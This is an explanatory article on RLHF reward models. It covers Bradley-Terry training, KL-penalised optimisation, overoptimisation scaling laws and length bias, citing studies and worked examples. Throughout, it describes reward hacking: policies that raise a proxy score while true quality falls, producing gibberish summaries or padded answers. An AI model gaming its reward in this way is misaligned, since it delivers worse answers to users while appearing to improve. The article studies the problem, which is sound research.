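# Why accurate reward models can still make language models worse

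## How a reward model is trained, tested and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It exists because most people can pick the better of two summaries or replies, though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one stage of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

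A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. Even if the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred in most test pairs, a language model trained to maximize that score can still get worse, often by writing longer, more heavily formatted answers.

### From preferences to a score

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, where researchers call it the policy.

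Next, developers collect preference pairs. An annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator doesn't have to be a paid worker or even a person. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets: one with human labels, one with labels from Stack Exchange upvotes, and one in which a language model was told to write better and worse answers.

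Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of a language model, adding a small output layer that converts the model's internal state (commonly at the last real token of the response) into one number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

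P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator picks A. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

averaged over all the pairs. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the annotator did choose A, and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a pair in the wrong order pushes harder on the model than a pair in the right order.

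Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would have given the same probability and loss, because the data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Researchers have to set the zero point by convention.

The loss also doesn't depend on why the annotator preferred a response. The reward model can lower it by relying on any feature that tends to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not that feature made the response good.

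Developers set some pairs aside before training to test the reward model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The standard reward models of Singhal and colleagues reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% on their three datasets. Annotators disagree with one another, which limits how accurate any model can be. Held-out accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between scores, so a pair that the model gets right by a hundredth of a point counts as much as one that it gets right by five points.

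Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark pairs can differ substantially from on-policy responses, which the policy itself writes during training. When they do, accuracy on the benchmark may be misleading.

### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This repeats over many batches. The usual objective is to maximise

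average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy as it now stands and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of one have moved from those of the other: it is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses that the policy writes, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two purposes for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

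The objective has an exact optimum. For a prompt x and a response y,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x).

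Because the optimum depends exponentially on the score, a modest difference in score can outweigh a large difference in starting probability. Suppose two responses have starting probabilities of 10% and 1%, and the rarer one scores two points higher. With β = 1, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and it remains the less likely of the two. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and it becomes more than five times as likely as the other. The effect is the same whether the two points reflect real quality or the reward model's mistake.

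In practice, training only approximates this optimum. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes a response more probable when it scores above an additional learned model's estimate, and limits the size of each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Its distance from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

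Policy degradation is a fall in true reward, the quality that the reward model's score is meant to represent, while the score keeps rising. The training curve doesn't show this fall, so researchers need another measure of quality. They can ask people to compare outputs, which is slow and expensive. They can also score outputs with a separate, usually larger, "gold" reward model that is never used to train the policy. This is cheap, but the gold model may have its own flaws. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, researchers can count the correct ones, but most requests to a chat assistant don't have checkable answers.

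### How the problem came to light

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained policies with PPO. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

They then tested how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. As distance from the starting policy increased, the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries rose under light optimisation, flattened, and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. At the largest distances, the reward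 model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. A policy about 250 nats from the starting policy summarised a post about a broken fridge with the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", followed by a string of question marks and a plea for help. The other samples follow nearly the same template, but still convey the rough gist of each post.

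The reward models from this project did well on their tests. The 6.7-billion-parameter version matched a labeler's choice between news summaries 66.5% of the time, though its training comparisons included no news summaries. Labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time. The model was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher in about 97% of cases.

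In another test, human editors improved summaries by shortening them. The same reward model scored the better version higher only 63 to 66% of the time (the paper's main text and appendix differ slightly), while people preferred it 76% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was also tested on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. It usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The pleas for help in the degraded samples look like a more extreme result of a similar bias, though Stiennon and colleagues did not draw that connection and the reward models were different versions.

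Tracing such curves in detail with human labels costs too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as chosen. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which counted by definition as the true score.

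The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Training past the peak is what the field calls overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each setting, the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

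The first is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly after its peak, returning to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings.

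Gao and colleagues also argued that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not cause the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. The gold score would then rise by only a fraction of the proxy's gain, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), but it would always rise. They attributed most of the decline to the policy moving towards answers of a kind that the proxy's training data did not cover. For example, answer length might go with quality throughout the training data but not beyond it. They mentioned having seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

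The experiment's main weakness is that it treats the gold reward model's scores as the truth. It measures only the gap between two reward models and leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

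Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

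### The puzzle

Reward models from the same project could match human labelers about as well as the labelers matched each other, and also drive a policy into gibberish. Accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it still has some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs held up equally well under optimisation.

An accurate reward model may still make a language model worse because held-out accuracy counts correct orderings on a fixed set of pairs, while training depends on scores for whatever the policy writes. The preference data may also contribute. Longer answers win somewhat more often than shorter ones, so the reward model can learn to favor length itself; Singhal and colleagues traced most of the reward gained in two of their three settings to longer output. Lists, bold text, headings and emojis can also predict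 an annotator's choice without making the answer any better. Some of the fault may lie in the code, where a reward model may compute its score partly over padding tokens, the filler that brings all the sequences in a batch to the same length. If people really do want longer and more formatted answers, some of the apparent damage may not be harmful.

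## The case that accuracy measures the wrong thing

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The starting policy gives reply A with probability 0.60, reply B with probability 0.38 and reply C with probability 0.02. Reply A has 150 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and a quality of 1.0. Reply B has 300 tokens and a slightly higher quality of 1.2. Reply C is rambling, with 900 tokens and a quality of 0.2. The reward model has learned a crude rule that scores each reply by dividing its number of tokens by 100.

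The rule does well in an accuracy test that draws two replies from the starting policy and discards the pair if they are the same. The probability of drawing A and B is 2 × 0.60 × 0.38 = 0.456, compared with 0.024 for A and C and 0.015 for B and C. The rule orders A and B correctly because B is longer and better, but it gets both pairs with C wrong. Its accuracy is 0.456 / 0.495, or 92%, which is higher than Singhal and colleagues' standard reward models achieved on any of their datasets.

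If we then train the model against the score, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 gives A a weight of 0.60 × e^1.5, or 2.7, B a weight of 0.38 × e^3, or 7.6, and C a weight of 0.02 × e^9, or 162. C therefore ends with 94% of the probability, and mean quality falls from 1.06 to 0.26. Tripling the penalty to β = 3 makes the fall smaller but doesn't prevent it.

| Reply | Quality | Score | Probability at start | At β = 3 | At β = 1 |
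|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Mean quality | | | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

In fact no value of β helps here. As 1/β grows from zero, mean quality at the optimum changes at a rate equal to the covariance of score and quality. That covariance is a sum over pairs of replies, in which each pair contributes

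(probability of one) × (probability of the other) × (score gap) × (quality gap)

with a minus sign if the pair is in the wrong order. At the start, A and B contribute +0.07, because they are common but close together in both score and quality. The two pairs with C contribute −0.12. They are rare, but the gaps are huge. The total is negative from the outset, and it stays negative as C becomes more common. Accuracy counts each of these pairs by how often it turns up and leaves out the size of both gaps.

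Best-of-n behaves differently because it uses only the order of the scores. Mean quality rises to 1.09 with n = 2 and 1.10 with n = 3, since the larger sample mostly replaces A with B. But the chance of drawing at least one C is 1 − 0.98^n, and C is always selected when it appears. By n = 8 mean quality is below its starting level, and at n = 100 it is 0.33.

The numbers are invented, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar pattern. It splits a reward model's score into a true part and a spurious part, and gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

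### Errors among the highest scores

For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a condition for this rise and fall. Let the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Best-of-2 helps whenever correct answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time, which here means μc > μw. At large n only the extreme scores matter. If σw > σc, the best-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the best-scoring correct one, at roughly

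n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

The formula only approximates the crossing point, and the peak in accuracy may lie elsewhere. Still, it shows that two reward models can have similar pairwise accuracy but very different values of n*. Suppose correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reward model orders 74% of correct–wrong pairs properly, and n* is about 270,000. If that standard deviation is 1.4 instead, pairwise accuracy is still 72%, but n* is about 23. Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution, would tend to make the crossing happen at a smaller n.

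*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar view from theory. It attributes overoptimisation mainly to errors among the responses with the highest rewards, because the exponential in the KL-penalised optimum magnifies those errors far more than errors lower down. In its calculations, the achievable win rate was close to the best possible once the reward model ordered the top 40% of responses correctly. A reward model could therefore be very poor at telling bad responses from terrible ones, and much less accurate as a result, yet still train a good policy.

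*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best policy available and the one that training produced. In a variant of the three-reply example, C's starting probability is cut to 1 in 10,000 and the difference goes to B. Accuracy on the starting policy's pairs rises to 99.96%, but the error still does harm under enough optimisation. At β = 1 the reward model now does no harm, and C ends with only 7% of the probability. At β = 0.6, where optimisation is stronger, C ends with 83%, and mean quality falls from 1.08 to 0.37.

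More data from the starting policy wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model of limited flexibility can't match human judgement everywhere, so fitting it to the starting policy's responses gives the best approximation for those responses. Even with unlimited labels, that approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

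They showed the shift in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a small neural network as the reward model. The network ranked pairs from the starting policy well. As the policy changed, the network's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and true reward rose and then fell.

Ackermann and colleagues then tested a correction on language models by retraining the reward model during the run on the same preference pairs, reweighted towards responses that the current policy would write. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. But the method also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, which weakens the evidence that the changing responses were the problem. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference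 point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model.

### Rare errors take time to matter

In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO push a response up or down in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score, so rare responses get little push at first.

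In the three-reply example, the average score at the start is 2.22. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the initial push on B is 0.38 × (3 − 2.22) = 0.30, and the push on C is 0.02 × (9 − 2.22) = 0.14. B therefore gains faster at first, and mean quality climbs to about 1.13 before C takes over and lowers it towards 0.2. Someone who stopped the run early would conclude that the reward model was fine.

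*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this delay. If a reward model is wrong only about responses that the starting policy rarely writes, then for a limited time the policy it trains stays close to the one that the true reward would have trained. The rarer those responses are at the start, the longer this lasts, but the probability they can have shrinks exponentially with the training time covered. The proof covers simplified policies on a single prompt with exact gradients. The result is a reason for caution about the three-reply example, because a mistake that the policy would reach only after a very long training run may never matter in practice.

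The same analysis shows that some errors help. A mediocre response that the policy writes often can gain probability early in training while a rare but excellent response loses it, leaving the policy stuck on the mediocre one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. In the simplified setting, this mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. An accuracy test would count the low score as an error whenever it compared the mediocre response with a worse one that scored higher.

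### Ten reward models, each taken as the truth

A direct experiment on accuracy and outcomes dates from 2024, when Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained all ten on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as gold while the other nine served as proxies, for 90 pairings in all. The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and PPO with no KL penalty, and measured the result with what they called the normalised drop ratio:

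(gold score after optimising the proxy − gold score at the start) / (gold score after optimising the gold model − gold score at the start)

A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model would have. Zero means no improvement, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse.

The team measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs, and found that accuracy predicted the ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. This gap makes sense if accuracy is most informative about responses near the starting policy. In another set of PPO runs, the correlation rose from 0.48 with no KL penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one, then fell to 0.63 with a stronger one.

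Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The gold score hardly fell at any level of best-of-n when the gold reward model had no flipped labels, but it eventually declined under nearly all the proxies when the gold reward model had 15% of its labels flipped.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, which Gao and colleagues had ruled out as a cause of decline. Accuracy would then determine the outcome exactly. Half of each point of measured gain would be real with a 75% accurate reward model, and about nine tenths with a 90% accurate one. Several of the real pairings were far from these predictions, so their errors must have had some structure that accuracy didn't capture.

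Using five responses per prompt instead of two, and checking all ten pairs among them, raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed number of responses in the test set, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the set grew. However, labels are usually the main expense. With the number of pairwise comparisons held constant, extra responses per prompt helped predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO.

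Testing on responses from the model used as the starting policy didn't consistently help either. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n, lower than with the original RewardBench responses, and 0.65 for PPO, slightly higher. This is evidence against the view that measuring accuracy on the policy's own output is enough to fix the problem, but it is weaker evidence against the distribution-shift argument, because those responses came from the policy before training and the trouble is supposed to come later.

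The quality of the responses in the test pairs did matter. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle. For best-of-n, accuracy was more predictive on pairs of middling and poor responses. The researchers suggested that PPO optimizes the policy more strongly and so depends more on ranking very good answers correctly, which fits the claim in *Chasing the Tail*.

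The design probably makes accuracy look like a better measure than it is. Randomly flipped labels produce fairly unsystematic errors, and all ten reward models shared a base model and a set of prompts. In another best-of-n test, the correlation was considerably lower among reward models trained on different portions of the data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

### Perfect accuracy and slow training

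Accuracy can also fail to show whether the reward model gives the policy anything to learn from. Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the scale of the scores, so the researchers normalised their reward models to a common scale before comparing them.

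When the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, policy gradient has almost no slope to follow. The theorem puts a floor under the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The floor is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises the minimum time tenfold. It applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. The main step in the proof is to show that the slope can't suddenly steepen along the way, because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient.

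This leads to a theorem that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, and an almost completely inaccurate one that does it quickly. The accurate model puts every response in the right order but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than everything else and orders the rest badly. Policy gradient then raises that response's probability quickly, if the starting policy gives it a reasonable probability to begin with. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, which no real language model has.

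To test the idea on real models, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and the dataset's. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. This model had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training the policy with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

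After one epoch, or pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the dataset's pairs had a correlation of −0.51. The researchers acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and six reward models is a small sample. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

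In tests of publicly available reward models with several starting policies, the best reward model also depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

All of this explains slow improvement but not decline, because a policy that barely moves stays about as good as it was. If a reward model orders every possible reply to a prompt correctly, the covariance of score and quality can't be negative, so the KL-penalised optimum for that prompt is at least as good as the starting point. True reward can therefore fall only if the reward model ranks some replies in the wrong order.

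One hint about decline is that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's pairs but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises at the expense of the true reward. The reward model trained only on the dataset's pairs scored 76% on such pairs and 59% on the policy's responses, while the one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63% and 66%. A developer who looked only at the usual kind of benchmark would have picked the first model, which was the worse one for training.

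### The "accuracy paradox"

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better language models than highly accurate ones. Using QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, the team trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved versions at many stages of training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%, and used each to train small, medium and large versions of T5, an older Google language model, with PPO. In all three tasks, the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models.

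The evidence for a paradox is thin. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. The best reward models used in training reached 69%, 77% and 70%. The evaluating models were barely more accurate than the best ones being tested, and no people compared the answers. Picking the top result from many noisy runs may also favour reward models of middling accuracy, because there are more of them.

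The runs also ended whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point, as a guard against reward hacking, so the experiment compared gains over a limited distance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they didn't isolate that cause. Reward variance is another possible reason, but their data support it only in part. The best reward model's scores varied more than the most accurate one's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

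### Accuracy still helps

Accuracy does go with better policies. Wen and colleagues found positive correlations between the two in both of their main settings. In a more realistic test, where public reward models picked the best of 32 responses and GPT-4o judged the results, the higher-scoring reward models also tended to do better. Razin and colleagues regard accuracy as a protection against reward hacking. They found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward while moving less from the starting policy. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

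The correlation is not reliable, though. When Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models, standard accuracy and their three modified versions all had correlations below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative. The version that ignored misordered pairs when the rejected response scored below the policy's average usually correlated better with the gain than standard accuracy did. Accuracy may also be more useful for spotting bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports nearly the same PPO results for reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5.

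Even a strong correlation between accuracy and policy quality would mean only that the more accurate of two reward models usually trains the better policy. Both could still make the policy worse than it was before training. To rule that out, a developer would need to know that the reward model doesn't give very high scores to any kind of bad reply that the policy could learn to produce. Testing on held-out pairs can't establish this if the pairs contain no such replies, or too few to affect overall accuracy.

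The argument about accuracy leaves open what kind of reply that would be. The three-reply example assumes a reward model that scores by length, and showing whether reward models learn anything like that rule requires evidence from real preference data.

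## The case that preference data teach length as a shortcut

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data learn something close to the length rule in the three-reply example. Length is a shortcut when it predicts which response annotators chose but isn't what made that response better. *DynaCF* (2026) lists it among the superficial features that reward models often rely on, and notes that optimising a policy against the score can amplify that reliance. The size of the effect needs explaining, because policies trained on annotators' choices can end up writing twice as much even though annotators choose the longer response only somewhat more often than the shorter one.

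### From a slight imbalance to a strong bias

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. The difference is tiny in HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, where chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). In the data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs.

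Suppose a reward model could see only which of two responses was longer. If the longer response were preferred in 58% of pairs, the model would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one higher by log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 points. Its average loss would be 0.680, compared with 0.693 for guessing, so the shortcut would lower the loss by less than 2%. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) points out that a reward model can exploit even a gain this small.

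Whether a lead of a third of a point matters depends on what else the reward model has learned. Write the score of a response as

score = a × length + b × everything else

where length and everything else are unrelated, and each varies between responses to the same prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and length is then

a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the correlation is 0.29. Lowering b to 0.3 raises it to 0.71, although the weight on length hasn't changed. If the reward model has learned little else, its scores will mostly follow length even when the labels favour length only slightly.

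Most of the other differences between responses are hard to learn. To tell whether an answer about C macros is correct, a model has to know C, and the next pair may be about Korean pronunciation. Length can be judged the same way on every topic, and reward models represent it very clearly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the internal values from which five reward models compute their scores, to separate wordy correct answers to maths questions from concise correct ones. The classifiers would rank a random wordy answer above a random concise one 84% of the time for the oldest reward model and at least 99.6% of the time for the other four.

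Held-out accuracy doesn't expose the shortcut, because the test pairs usually have the same imbalance as the training pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* notes that a length-biased model can raise its overall accuracy just by doing well on the 58% of pairs where the longer response won.

### Three datasets in 2023

Three years ago, Singhal and colleagues ran the experiment that made length bias a research topic in its own right. Earlier researchers had noticed that outputs grew longer during RLHF, but they mostly attributed this to PPO. Singhal's team trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a small model by current standards. They used three datasets, which were WebGPT, with about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions; Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers and their upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of dialogue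 replies from a language model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average output after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
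| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

They calculated the correlation within each set of eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged the results. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a correlation across prompts would partly reflect that.

WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance of the three but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Its reward model was also the least accurate, only about six points better than always choosing the longer response. Given the formula above, we would expect this from a model that had learned little apart from length. RLCD fits this explanation less well, since its reward model was 80% accurate and its scores still followed length closely, but RLCD also had the largest imbalance.

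A larger model didn't change much. When the researchers trained reward models from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose only slightly.

In one published example of this growth in length, the starting policy was asked why adults don't roll out of bed and answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer ran to several sentences on discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and ended by saying that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. In another example, the longer answer was also better. The starting policy wrongly said that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups, while the trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through the other options at length.

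### Separating length from the rest of the gain

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the rise in score came from longer outputs and how much from better outputs of the same length. They sorted the outputs of the starting policy and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting policy's average score from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of outputs in it from both policies:

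non-length reward gain = Σ nₖ × (trained score in bucket k − starting score in bucket k) / Σ nₖ

For example, suppose there are two length buckets. The starting policy writes 80 short outputs with an average reward of 0.0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1.0. The trained policy writes 20 short outputs that average 0.1 and 80 long ones that average 1.1. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The gain within each bucket is 0.1, so the non-length reward gain is 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing more long outputs.

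The non-length gain was 0.02 out of 0.82 on WebGPT and 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD. Stack had the largest share, at 0.48 out of 0.89, but the researchers suspected this was partly because its starting policy already wrote answers close to the length limit and couldn't gain much by extending them. They also thought technical questions might depend more on features other than length.

The measure has a weakness on WebGPT and Stack, where the outputs before and after PPO had few lengths in common. A bucket with outputs from only one policy can't show any gain. To get more overlap, the researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT output to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack, and fell to 19% on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

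These shares are smaller than the correlations alone would predict. Suppose that length and everything else in the two-part formula for the score are normally distributed under the starting policy. The KL-penalised optimum then raises length by a/β standard deviations and everything else by b/β. The gain in score is a²/β from length and b²/β from the rest, so length's share is the square of the correlation. Other features should therefore have supplied 48% of the gain on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 55% on RLCD. PPO relied on length considerably more than this, probably because a policy can lengthen its answers in much the same way for every prompt, while making them more accurate or relevant takes a different change each time.

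### A reward for length alone

If the reward model was contributing little beyond length, then replacing it with a token counter should make little difference. Singhal and colleagues tried this with the reward

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

which is highest when an output has exactly L tokens and falls on either side. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, kept the KL penalty, and ran PPO as before.

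Policies trained with a reward based only on length did about as well as those trained with the learned reward models. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

The judge in these comparisons was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The researchers warned that it might favour longer outputs. If it does, the length-only policy could win without being any better.

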